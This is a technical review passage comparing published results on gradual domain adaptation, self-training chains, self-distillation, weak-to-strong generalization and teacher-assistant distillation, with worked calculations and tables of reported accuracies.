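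**Equal class sizes.** The model has no bias term, because the best boundary between balanced clouds passes through the origin. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) includes a bias and unequal classes. With a large imbalance, self-training still improves on the initial classifier but performs much worse than training on true labels, because the weights and the bias drift out of proportion. Takahashi proposes fixing the bias at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to hard labels, which almost closes the gap in his calculations.

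### What the published analyses prove

Kumar, Ma and Liang's result for Gaussian classes is the closest published one to this case, because it allows the centres to move. For a pure rotation with the centres at the minimum distance from the origin, it limits each step to about 14 degrees. It also requires the starting classifier to be within about 14 degrees of the best one, and restricts each new classifier to within about 29 degrees of the last.

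The theorem's idealised learner recovers the best classifier in every domain, so the theorem can't be used to choose the best $T$. The averaging rule lags behind the clusters because it goes only part of the way in each round. With unlimited data, repeating it many times in each domain would remove the lag. The trade-off over $T$ comes from finite samples, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The other exact analyses have no shift. Oymak and Gulcu prove upper and lower bounds on the new angle that meet as the dimension and sample size grow in proportion, provided the initial classifier is less than 90 degrees off. They then apply the result repeatedly, using a fresh batch of the same size each round. More rounds help only if the batches are large enough, since below some size each round adds more noise than it removes. In their simulations, three rounds on fresh batches did noticeably better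 than twenty rounds on one batch, where the classifier tended to keep repeating its own mistakes.

He, Yan and Tan (2021) study the same averaging rule in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*. In their formulas, a classifier that starts less than 90 degrees from the correct direction improves with every round, and one that starts more than 90 degrees away gets worse, as in the 120-degree jump. Most of the gain comes in the first round or two.

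Their "generalization error", however, is the gap between test loss and training loss, not the rate of wrong predictions. He, Yan and Tan find that a ridge penalty reduces this gap when the classes overlap heavily, but in their Gaussian model the penalty only divides the classifier by a constant, so every prediction, and therefore the error rate, stays the same.

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) shows that self-training by gradient descent also reaches the optimal classifier for a wider family of mixtures than Gaussians, and that a constant number of labelled examples is enough to start it.

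Takahashi asks the question closest to this report's, whether a few large updates work better than many small ones. Each update uses a fresh batch of the same size, so more updates mean more data. He finds that with few updates, it is best to change the classifier a lot each time, using fairly hard labels and discarding doubtful examples. With many updates, soft labels and a weak penalty work better, because small changes accumulate information from the batches with almost no noise. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, although Takahashi notes that rigorous proofs have often confirmed its predictions for convex problems like this one.

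Small updates average out noise because the classifier changes slowly, but this also makes it fall behind a moving target, so the advice to make many small updates doesn't carry over directly to shifting data. If the rotating-cloud classifier moves only a small fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new value in each round, then with $N$ fixed, the error depends on $\eta T$ rather than on $T$ alone. With 10,000 examples, the best value of $\eta T$ leaves an error of about 14 degrees, slightly worse than six full updates.

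### Repeating on the same data

Self-distillation removes the fresh data as well. A model trains on a labelled dataset, then each new model of the same design trains on the previous one's predictions for the same inputs. Any benefit from more rounds must therefore come from the retraining itself.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyse this for regression with a penalty on complicated functions. They split the labels into components, from those the model represents easily to those it represents only with difficulty. Each round multiplies component $k$ by

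$$\frac{g_k}{g_k + \lambda_t},$$

where $g_k$ is larger for easier components and $\lambda_t$ is the strength of the penalty in round $t$. If $\lambda_t$ stayed at 0.1, a component with $g_k = 1$ would retain 62% of its size after five rounds and one with $g_k = 0.1$ would retain 3%.

The first few rounds therefore tend to remove noise, but later rounds also remove the signal, until the solution collapses to zero. Even with no shift and no new data, there is a best number of rounds, because more rounds regularise more strongly. Hard labels prevent this particular collapse in the rotating model because each round resets every pseudo-label to +1 or −1.

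In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) reach the opposite conclusion, that more rounds never hurt. Their procedure mixes the true labels back in at every round, with a separately tuned weight each time. With perfect tuning, an extra round can't do worse, because some choice of weight always reproduces the previous result. For linear regression on data of rank $r$ (the number of independent directions in the inputs), $r$ rounds are enough to get all the benefit.

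Pareek and colleagues also show that the gain can be large in a favourable family of problems, where the true signal lies exactly along the direction in which the data vary most. There, $r$ rounds reduce the excess error by a factor of at least $0.98r$ compared with ordinary ridge regression. The proven gain over a single round of self-distillation is much smaller, a factor of $(0.99/512)r$, which guarantees an improvement only when the rank $r$ is above 517. On real regression tasks, they measured reductions in test error of up to 47%.

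Gradual self-training can't use this procedure because it has no true labels after the source. It can correct the classifier only with fresh unlabelled examples, and how well that works depends on the shape of the classes.

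## Experiments that vary the number and placing of steps

The best number of steps for the rotating clusters can be calculated exactly, but only for two round clouds and one training rule. For photographs, digits and forest plots, it has to be found by experiment. Some experiments add a step by supplying fresh unlabelled examples from a point along the shift, and others by interpolating between existing examples. The averages, regrouped tables and worked examples below are this reference's calculations from the published figures.

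### One jump against a chain

Kumar, Ma and Liang compared gradual self-training with three alternatives. Target accuracy was roughly as follows:

| Training | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 32% | 75% |
| Self-training on the target | 33% | 77% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38% | 79% |
| Gradual self-training | 88% | 84% |

Self-training on everything at once uses the same unlabelled examples as the chain but ignores their order. On the digits, the extra examples raise accuracy about 5 points above the direct jump, and taking them in order adds another 50. On Portraits, the two gains are about 2 and 5 points. So in this comparison, most of the chain's advantage comes from the order of the examples rather than their number.

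However, other methods can make a single jump more accurately than self-training. He and colleagues also tested three established one-step methods, which train a network so that source and target examples have similar features. On Color-Shift MNIST, the best of these reached 65.8%, while self-training directly on the target reached 40.5%. Gradual self-training through two given intermediate domains did only slightly better than the best one-step method, at 67.6%. On Cover Type the gradual method did no better (66.9% against 67.0%), but it was ahead by 10 points on Rotated MNIST and by 3 on Portraits. It also used unlabelled examples from the two intermediate domains, which the one-step methods could not use.

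Better methods can further reduce the benefit of a chain. FlowGDA, the method in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (October 2026), reaches 92.6% on Rotated MNIST with no intermediate domain and 97.0% with six, a gain of about 4 points. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found that a chain added 55 points to self-training, but they used different networks and data splits, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

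### Varying the number of steps with the batch size fixed

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the number of steps, $T$. They varied $T$ for three values of $n$ on each of the four usual datasets, and each additional step added $n$ examples. They repeated every setting 20 times with the same three-layer network. The path was always the one the dataset provides, such as the rotation from 0 to 60 degrees.

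For every $n$, target error first fell and then rose as $T$ increased. The fall is what one would expect from shorter gaps.

The rise can't come from shrinking batches, because $n$ stayed the same. Short gaps can't explain it either, because at worst they would make the extra steps unnecessary. That leaves the error that each round of retraining adds. In the cluster model, error levels off when every step uses fresh data, because each round removes most of the error from the round before, whereas the networks seem to keep more of it.

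If sampling noise causes the rise, larger batches should move the lowest point of the curve to a larger $T$, because each round then adds less noise. They should make less difference if the rise comes from the network repeating its own mistakes. The experiment's design can distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't discuss how the best $T$ depends on $n$.

Some indirect evidence points to sampling noise. Wang and colleagues had 45,000 images to divide among the intermediate domains of Color-Shift MNIST, so a chain of 25 steps could use at most 1,875 images in each domain without repeating any. He and colleagues used 50,000 images at each end of the same kind of shift, and their accuracy had not fallen after 25 steps. They also used a different network, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

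### Given and generated domains

He and colleagues used a grid of settings to test GOAT, their method for generating domains along the shortest path. They supplied between zero and four given intermediate domains and generated between zero and four more in each gap. Each figure is an average over five runs with a 95% confidence interval. (Some versions of the paper print the table captions in the wrong order. The figures here follow the paper's later comparison table, which identifies the datasets correctly.)

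With $g$ given domains and $k$ generated in each gap, the chain has $(g+1)(k+1)$ steps. Several cells of the grid therefore have the same number of steps but a different mix of given and generated domains. There are three ways to take four steps:

| Dataset | 3 given | 1 given, 1 generated per gap | 3 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 66.3% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 73.9% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
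| Portraits | 80.7% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Cover Type | 66.9% | 68.5% | 66.2% |

Generated domains work as well as given ones on Color-Shift MNIST but are 18 points worse on Rotated MNIST, even though the classifier is retrained the same number of times.

The difference comes from the path. Color-Shift MNIST adds the same constant to every pixel, so every image moves by the same amount in the same direction. For such a shift, the matching with the lowest total squared distance pairs each image with its own shifted copy, and the image actually moves along the straight line between them. GOAT matches features rather than pixels, so this holds only approximately, but the approximation seems good, judging by the results.

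If given and generated domains are interchangeable here, accuracy should depend only on the total number of steps. The grid supports this quite well:

| Steps $T$ | Accuracy with different mixes of given and generated domains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 54.2%, 54.4% |
| 3 | 63.2%, 67.6% |
| 5 | 77.4%, 79.1% |
| 10 | 84.4%, 85.3% |
| 15 | 90.3%, 91.8% |
| 20 | 90.4%, 91.0% |
| 25 | 91.3% |

The largest difference within a row is 4.4 points, at three steps, and the two confidence intervals overlap. With no given domains, four generated ones raise accuracy from 40.5% to 79.1%. Accuracy stops improving at about 15 steps, when each step changes the pixels by about 0.07. FlowGDA reports 99.2% on a dataset of the same name, so the limit of about 91% is probably due to the method rather than the data.

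Rotated MNIST behaves very differently. Four given domains raise accuracy from 50.3% to 75.5%, while four generated domains lower it slightly, to 47.5%. With two generated domains it is 47.2%, and there the confidence interval doesn't overlap with that of the direct jump. Generated domains begin to help only when the real ones are close together:

| Given domains | Gap between real domains | No generated domains | Average with 1 to 4 generated per gap |
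|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| 1 | 22.5° | 56.3% | 55.8% |
| 2 | 15° | 61.6% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 11.25° | 66.3% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 9° | 75.5% | 84.2% |

In the 120-degree example, one well-placed real domain was enough to correct the matching. For these digits, a single domain at the midpoint leaves gaps of 22.5 degrees, which still seem too wide.

When generated domains help, the first one in each gap provides most of the gain. With three given domains, adding one generated domain per gap raises accuracy from 66.3% to 74.0%, and with more it stays between 73.2% and 74.4%. A chain with four given domains and no generated ones reaches 75.5% in five steps, which is higher than any chain with three given domains reaches in up to 20. Gradual self-training could still improve on this dataset, but adding points to the same interpolated path beyond the first in each gap doesn't improve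 it.

On Portraits, four given intermediate domains raise accuracy from 73.3% to 82.0%. Generating zero, one, two, three or four more between each consecutive pair gives 82.0, 82.8, 83.6, 82.4 and 81.8%, respectively. The intervals are about ±1.5 points, so they all overlap, and the apparent peak at two generated domains per pair could easily be chance. Averaged over the whole grid, generated domains add about one point on this dataset.

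On Cover Type they add about two points. The given domains also help less there than on the other datasets, raising accuracy from 63.0% to 67.7%. No combination reaches 70%.

The extra accuracy from a given domain could have several sources. On Portraits, each given domain adds about 2,000 photographs that the classifier would not otherwise see. Before generating any domains, He and colleagues also train GOAT's encoder by self-training along the given ones, so additional given domains may improve the features as well as the path. Neither effect is visible on Color-Shift MNIST, but on Portraits the grid of results isn't enough to separate them.

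### The matching and the features

To find out whether the route matters, He and colleagues compared four ways of pairing examples on Rotated MNIST. They used two given domains and generated four more in each gap every time:

- Random pairing matches examples at random and gives each pair a random weight.
- Uniform pairing also matches examples at random but gives every pair the same weight.
- Optimal transport is GOAT's usual matching.
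- The true pairing matches each image with its own rotated copy.

All four pairing methods produce the same numbers of domains and generated examples, so only the pairing changes. Random and uniform pairing gave no real improvement over gradual self-training without generated domains. Optimal transport was clearly better and came close to the true pairing. In the grid, the same setting reached 70.3%, compared with 61.6% without generated domains.

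The comparison with random pairing rules out two simple explanations for the gain. The first is extra training, since the classifier trains for 10 passes over the data in each domain and so trains more on a longer chain. But random pairing gets the same amount of training without the benefit. The second is blending itself, which random pairing also does. Random pairs usually combine different digits, and the features of a blended 3 and 7 don't correspond to any stage of a rotation.

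The true pairing exists only because the same digits appear in neighbouring domains. So on this dataset, a given domain seems to add only new angles of the same digits. This makes the 25-point gain from four given domains easier to interpret, because it can't come from more varied handwriting.

He and colleagues also varied the layer of the network whose features they interpolate. Accuracy was much lower with raw pixels, highest with the second of four convolutional layers, and lower again with deeper layers. They don't explain the decline, but later layers of a network trained mainly on upright digits may discard information about angle. They also use the layer they chose on Rotated MNIST for the other image datasets, where a different layer might have worked better.

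### Order and position

Gradual self-training requires the domains to be in order. For Portraits, the dates of the photographs provide an order, but an unlabelled collection may have no dates. Chen and Chao (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, developed Intermediate Domain Labeler for this case. It recovers an order before self-training begins, and Wang and colleagues report that gradual self-training then performs well without a predefined order.

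*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* tests the effect of putting intermediate domains in the wrong order. The table below shows these results alongside the method's accuracy without intermediate domains.

| Order of the six domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
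| Some neighbours swapped | 95.6% | 98.0% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Random | 92.8% | 94.7% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Reversed | 90.7% | 92.6% | 79.8% | 69.2% |
| No intermediate domains | 92.6% | 94.7% | 80.9% | 71.6% |

The six domains give almost no benefit when they are used in random order, although they contain the same examples as before. This agrees with the 2020 comparison in which Kumar and colleagues ignored the order of their data. Swapping neighbouring domains lowers accuracy by only one or two points, so a rough order, such as the date of a photograph, is probably good enough.

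The reversed order does worse than having no intermediate domains. If the six domains are evenly spaced and the source and target keep their places, the reversed chain first covers six sevenths of the distance from source to target in one step. It then goes back in small steps before making another jump of the same size to the target. Its path is 2.4 times as long as the direct one.

A random order is even longer on average, at 2.7 times the direct distance, yet it does better on all four datasets. Only 30% of random orders contain a step as long as the two in the reversed chain. The longest step may therefore matter more than the total length, as the margin argument suggests but the linear bound does not. The evidence is thin because the paper gives only one accuracy for each setting, with no measure of spread.

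The position of a single intermediate domain also matters, though less. On a rotation from 0 to 60 degrees, the paper varied the angle of one intermediate domain and ran each setting with five random seeds. Accuracy was highest and most stable near 30 degrees. It was slightly lower and varied more between runs when the domain was close to either end, but even the worst position was better than no intermediate domain. The midpoint also makes the largest step as small as possible, at 30 degrees, while a domain at 10 degrees leaves a step of 50.

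In another test, training of FlowGDA's transport networks was turned off for the early, middle or late part of the chain. This reduced accuracy on Portraits by 4.5, 2.4 and 1.5 points respectively, and the pattern on Cover Type was almost the same. Early steps therefore matter most for FlowGDA, unlike in the cluster model, where the last steps matter most.

These results don't necessarily conflict. FlowGDA keeps adjusting one encoder along the chain, so a poor start can affect everything that follows. Turning off training for part of the chain is also different from leaving those domains out. Deciding whether the cluster model is wrong about real data would require running the same test with gradual self-training.

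### The number of domains in later methods

The same paper reports accuracy for five numbers of intermediate domains:

| Intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 94.7% | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| One | 95.1% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| Two | 96.5% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Four | 96.8% | 99.2% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Six | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |

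The two MNIST datasets gain little after two intermediate domains, while Portraits is still improving at six. On Cover Type, one intermediate domain is 2.4 points worse than none, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all datasets. Without a measure of spread, we can't tell whether this drop is noise or the result of a badly placed domain.

None of the curves falls after two domains, unlike those of Wang and colleagues. Seven steps may be too few for errors to build up. FlowGDA also relies on labelled source features instead of pseudo-labels, so it avoids the main way errors accumulate in self-training. Its results are therefore good evidence about the size of the gaps, but weak evidence for how many rounds of self-training are safe.

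FlowGDA also divides the work within each gap into stages, so the number of stages can grow without adding domains or data. On Portraits, accuracy was 85.9% with one stage, 86.8% with two, 87.6% with four, 87.5% with six and 87.2% with eight. Smaller stages therefore helped only up to four stages, and the 0.4-point decline from four to eight may well be noise.

The other transport methods give less information about the best number:

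- Sagawa and Hino's method from 2022 uses normalizing flows, reversible networks that turn one distribution into another, to cope with intermediate domains that are few and far apart.
- The gradient-flow experiment of Zhuang and colleagues (2024), described earlier, favours retraining along the way over retraining once at the end.
- The bound in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), which uses a semi-dual form of optimal transport, depends on the total movement and therefore doesn't favour many small steps over a few large ones on the same route.

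The published rankings of these methods are not a reliable guide to the number of steps. The FlowGDA paper lists GOAT at 86.4% on Rotated MNIST and 83.6% on Portraits. These are the highest figures in the grid of results from He and colleagues, who rotated the digits by only 45 degrees and supplied at most four given domains, whereas FlowGDA had six.

### Why added steps stop helping

An added step may bring no improvement because the gaps are already small, because each step has too little data, or because the added domains lie off the true route. All of these can flatten the same curve of accuracy against $T$, so the curve alone doesn't identify the cause. Other changes to the experiment should have different effects in each case:

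| Cause | More examples per step | Another real domain | Better matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps already small | little effect | little effect | little effect |
| Too little data per step | helps | may help or harm | little effect |
| Added domains off the route | little effect | helps | helps |

Color-Shift MNIST is the clearest case in which the gaps between domains are already small. Beyond 15 steps, adding given or generated domains makes no noticeable difference. Each step has plenty of examples, and the match between given and generated domains suggests that the path is also correct.

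Rotated MNIST with few given domains is the clearest case of adaptation along the wrong path. Adding real domains helps there, but adding generated ones doesn't. Changing only the pairing also changes the result, and this is the best evidence that the path is the problem, because the number of steps and the amount of data stay fixed.

Too little data per step is harder to demonstrate as a cause of error. It is the most likely explanation for the rising error in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, since their domains are real and in order. To be confident of this, we would need to compare results across values of $n$ at the same $T$.

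On Portraits, real domains help much more than generated ones, but it remains unclear why. The generated domains may follow the wrong route, but each real domain also adds new photographs. The experiments that scrambled or ignored the order suggest that extra photographs alone add only one or two points. If so, most of the 9-point gain from four given domains comes from following the true route in smaller steps. This conclusion is tentative because it combines results from three different methods.

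Neither the grid of He and colleagues nor the sweep by Wang and colleagues tests dividing a fixed total of data into different numbers of steps, which is the experiment that matters most to someone with a fixed archive. In the grid, given domains add data and generated domains reuse it, while in the sweep every step adds a new batch. One could divide the 14,000 intermediate photographs in Portraits into 7 domains of 2,000, 14 of 1,000 and 28 of 500. Another run with 7 domains of 500 would show how much of any change comes from smaller batches rather than shorter gaps.

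### Choosing the number without target labels

Choosing the most accurate of several values of $T$ requires target labels, which are available in an experiment but not in an application. Published comparisons sometimes hide this difficulty. When He and colleagues compare GOAT with a rival method on Rotated MNIST and Portraits, they always report GOAT's best accuracy across four choices of the number of generated domains. For Portraits with two given domains, GOAT's best accuracy is 79.9% and its average over the four choices is 78.5%, compared with 79.8% for the rival.

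One proposal is to choose the number of steps with a validation set of target examples that have highly confident pseudo-labels. This means running the method with each candidate number and keeping the one whose classifier agrees best with those pseudo-labels. The approach makes sense if confident pseudo-labels are usually correct, which is likely when the shift is small.

After a large shift, this check can select the worst candidate. In the sliding example, the classes move from −1 and 1 to 2 and 4, and the source classifier has its boundary at 0. Every target example is farther from the boundary than any source example, so the classifier is more confident on the target examples, and it assigns them all to class B. A candidate that makes a single jump also assigns everything to class B, so it agrees perfectly with the validation set. The candidate that takes six steps is correct on every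 example but agrees with the validation set on only half of them. If we keep only the most confident half of the examples, those at 4, both candidates agree perfectly and the check can't distinguish them.

Changing which classifier assigns the pseudo-labels doesn't remove the problem. If each candidate labels its own validation set, its predictions will match the labels. If one candidate labels the set for all the others, the check favours whichever candidate's predictions are most similar to its own.

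The claim that GOAT generally needs no tuning holds for Portraits and Cover Type, where the four options usually differ by less than three points. On Color-Shift MNIST with no given domains, however, using one generated domain instead of four lowers accuracy from 79.1% to 54.4%.

A safer check is to run the chain twice, the second time with twice as many steps, and count how often the two final classifiers disagree on the target. If they disagree on 2% of the examples, their accuracies can't differ by more than 2 points, whatever the true labels are. The check therefore shows when doubling the number of steps has stopped mattering, without assuming that any pseudo-label is correct. It can't detect whether both classifiers are wrong, as they would be on a route that swaps the classes, or show which is better when they disagree often.

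Sometimes the labelled source data can be used to test step sizes. In Portraits, the labelled photographs are dated from 1905 to 1935. One could train on the earliest, treat the latest as a target, and see how many years a step can span before accuracy falls. This gives a step size, rather than a value of $T$, to use for later decades. It assumes that hairstyles and photography kept changing at a similar rate. Another limitation is that the first decades contain few photographs.

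With about a hundred target labels, we could detect a mistake as large as the one on Color-Shift MNIST, but we couldn't tell whether two or three generated domains are better on Portraits, where the difference is about one point. Suppose two candidates have accuracies around 83% and we measure each on its own sample of labelled target examples. Estimating the difference to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 110 labels per candidate, and estimating it to within one point takes about 11,000. Testing both candidates on the same examples usually requires fewer.

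## Chains of models of increasing or decreasing size

In a chain of models, capacity changes from one model to the next while the inputs can stay the same, so the Wasserstein distance can't measure the size of a step. Adding a model usually doesn't add new data or split a fixed amount of data among more models, because every model can train on the same inputs.

A chain can pass labels upward from small models to larger ones, as in bootstrapping, or downward from a large, accurate model to one small enough to run on a phone. The calculations below are original to this report unless attributed to a paper.

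### One link upwards

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether labels from a weak model could bring out the abilities of a much stronger one. They worked at OpenAI, and the weak model stood in for people who may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their procedure had three parts:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, then use it to label new examples.
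2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune the same larger model on true labels, to find the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap, and a student that copies its supervisor exactly has recovered none of it.

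The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles in which the model has to find the best first move, and reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer).

| Task | Share recovered in one link | When the gap grows | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
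| Language | over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | share rises with student size | small gain |
| Chess | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across small gaps | share falls | clear gain |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never over 20% | share doesn't fall | none |

### Three links instead of one

The last column comes from bootstrapping. For chess, Burns and colleagues used three links, with two intermediate model sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. The paper shows the sizes and accuracies only in graphs. As the student grew, accuracy levelled off with a single link but kept rising with three, and the largest students gained the most. The results for language and reward modelling come from preliminary experiments.

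Burns and colleagues explain the difference by how the recovered share depends on the gap. In chess, a single link works well across a small gap but badly across a large one, so several small gaps are better than one large one. On the other tasks, a large gap does no harm, so intermediate models don't help.

This explanation seems incomplete. Suppose every link recovers the same share $p$ of the gap between its supervisor and its own ceiling, however large that gap is, and the ceilings are evenly spaced in accuracy. After $n$ links, the chain has recovered

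$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p)^k$$

of the whole gap. With $p = 0.5$, one link recovers 50% and three recover 71%. With $p = 0.1$, one recovers 10% and three recover 19%. The formula has the same form as the lag of the classifier behind the rotating clusters, with $1-p$ as the fraction of the error that each round leaves behind, and here too more links always help.

So a chain should help even when links recover the same share of every gap. It fails to help only if links recover a larger share of large gaps than of small ones. For example, three links that each recover 31% do no better than one link that recovers 50%. Recovery could well depend on gap size in this way in the language tasks, where larger students recovered more.

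For reward modelling, three links should nearly double the gain if the share stays constant at 10%. If the whole gap were 15 points of accuracy, the difference would be only 1.3 points, which a preliminary experiment could easily miss. Alternatively, a model trained by a weak supervisor may be a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. Later work supports this, at least for mathematics.

### Chains that end below the direct jump

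Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, tested bootstrapping with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to make the smallest model an expert on mathematics problems. Each larger model then learned from the one before it by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own solutions, and each token (a word or part of a word) is scored by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. Each round of distillation used the same training problems. The percentages below are the highest scores on 6,300 test problems.

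| Final student | Directly from the 0.5B expert | Through intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

They ran five chains with this method and three with a variant that rewards only what the teacher learned during reinforcement learning. All eight ended with lower scores than the direct jump, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The sampling error of a single score is about half a point and each configuration ran only once, so the results don't firmly establish that intermediate models do harm, but they are fairly good evidence that intermediate models don't help substantially here.

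The intermediate models scored much higher than the expert they replaced. The 1.5B model reached 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the 0.5B expert, but was a slightly worse teacher for the 3B model. A 1.5B model that had become an expert through its own reinforcement learning scored 63.6% and was a far better teacher. Its 3B student reached about 71%.

We can express this as the share of the gap each link recovered, with the reinforcement-learning experts' scores as ceilings. The link from 0.5B to 1.5B recovered 55%, but the next link recovered only 36%. If it had also recovered 55%, the 3B model would have reached about 64% and beaten the direct jump. The assumption of a constant share therefore does not hold at the second link, where the teacher is the student from the first link.

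Bao and colleagues also fit a formula for the student's remaining error. For a given student and a teacher no larger than it, the error is proportional to

$$P_T^{\,0.27}\,(1-G_T)^{0.95},$$

where $P_T$ is the number of parameters in the teacher and $G_T$ is its score. A larger teacher is worse if the score stays the same. A teacher three times as large has to cut its own remaining error by about 27% just to break even, so the 1.5B model needed a score of about 56%.

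Much of the evidence for these exponents came from the chains, so the formula is more a description of them than a prediction. But it also passed a separate test. A 3B model taken from an early stage of its reinforcement learning scored 66.0%, slightly more than the 1.5B expert. Its 7B student reached only 73.8% (the formula had predicted 74.1%), while the 1.5B expert's 7B student reached 77.5% (predicted 77.1%).

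One possible reason is that only the smallest model in these chains learns the task directly, through reinforcement learning. Bao and colleagues suggest that each later step may pass on only some of that knowledge. An intermediate model can raise its score using what it learned in pretraining, but the larger student probably knows most of that already.

The training method may also explain why chess turned out differently. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on their supervisors' answers. When Bao and colleagues similarly fine-tuned the 14B model on solutions from the 0.5B expert, it lost 32 points and ended up near the expert's score. If training pulls the student towards its teacher like this, a more accurate intermediate teacher is valuable. On-policy distillation pulls less strongly. Bao and colleagues ran their chains only with on-policy distillation, so their results don't separate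 the effect of the method from that of the task.

### When a teacher is too large

Downward chains usually use knowledge distillation. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all classes, so it also learns which wrong classes the teacher assigns relatively high probability. The student usually fits the true labels at the same time, unlike in gradual self-training.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found that the most accurate teacher did not produce the best student. They trained an image classifier with two convolutional layers using teachers with 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. Larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as teacher size increased.

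They attribute the rise to the larger teacher's better predictions. They attribute the fall to the larger teacher possibly computing something too complex for the student to imitate, and to its greater certainty, which leaves less information about the other classes in its probabilities. Newer models can show the same pattern. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, the 0.5B student reached 40.8% with a 3B teacher, 39.0% with a 7B teacher and 37.7% with a 14B teacher.

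Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed adding a teacher assistant, a model of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. With a 10-layer teacher and a 2-layer student, they report these accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

| Training of the student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 70.16% | 41.09% |
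| Directly from the teacher | 72.57% | 44.57% |
| 8-layer assistant | 72.75% | 44.28% |
| 6-layer assistant | 73.15% | 44.57% |
| 4-layer assistant | 73.51% | 44.92% |

"Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant" concludes that an assistant of any size improves on direct distillation. Its CIFAR-100 results don't support this, since the student does worse with an 8-layer assistant than with none, and no better with a 6-layer one.

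The figure of 44.57% for direct distillation may be wrong, however. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (Son, Na and colleagues, 2020) reports 42.56% for the same kind of network. With that baseline, all three assistants help, and the best adds 2.4 points instead of 0.35. The higher figure is also identical to the result for the 6-layer assistant, so it could be a copying error.

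The best assistant had four layers, although six is halfway between the student's two and the teacher's ten. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that a 4-layer network's accuracy is close to the midpoint between the accuracies of the teacher and the student. They found the same pattern with residual networks, another type of image classifier, and suggest choosing the assistant by accuracy instead of size. The evidence for this rule is weak because the best and worst of the four residual-network assistants differed by less than 0.4 points, and every figure is the best test accuracy from 120 trials with different settings.

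### How many assistants

Mirzadeh and colleagues also argue that the best chain uses every available intermediate size. They reason that adding a missing size improves the next model, which makes it a better teacher, and so on down to the student. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the chain with assistants of 8, 6 and 4 layers did better than any shorter one.

Son and colleagues extended the chain to seven assistants, one for every number of layers from nine to three:

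| Assistants | Plain chain | Dense chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.56% | 42.56% |
| 1 | 44.57% | 45.85% |
| 3 | 45.14% | 48.92% |
| 7 | 44.07% | 49.56% |

In the plain chain, seven assistants do worse than one, and the argument for using every size fails even in a shorter chain. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, adding an 8-layer assistant above a 6-layer one makes the 6-layer model more accurate, but Son and colleagues show that it makes the final 2-layer student less accurate. The more accurate 6-layer model was therefore a worse teacher, although the difference may be small enough to be noise.

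Son and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call an error avalanche, in which each assistant learns some of the mistakes of the one above it, adds its own and passes both on. Neighbouring models got more of the same examples wrong in plain chains than in dense chains. The true labels didn't prevent this, and Son and colleagues suggest that the 2-layer student is too small to learn from the labels how to correct such errors.

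In the dense chain, every model learns from all the larger ones, including the original teacher, so the student can learn the right answer from the teacher even if the last assistant has it wrong. Accuracy keeps rising up to seven assistants, although the last four add only 0.6 points. With three assistants, randomly leaving out some of the teachers during training raised accuracy from 48.92% to 50.15%. Having many teachers isn't enough by itself, since a student that learned from four independently trained models with 10, 8, 6 and 4 layers reached only 43.25%.

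This remedy works because the data distribution stays the same, so the original teacher is as reliable for the last student as it was for the first assistant. When the distribution shifts, the source classifier becomes less reliable with every step, and adding its labels to those of the latest classifier could bring back the errors that gradual adaptation is meant to avoid.

### A gap in learning ability

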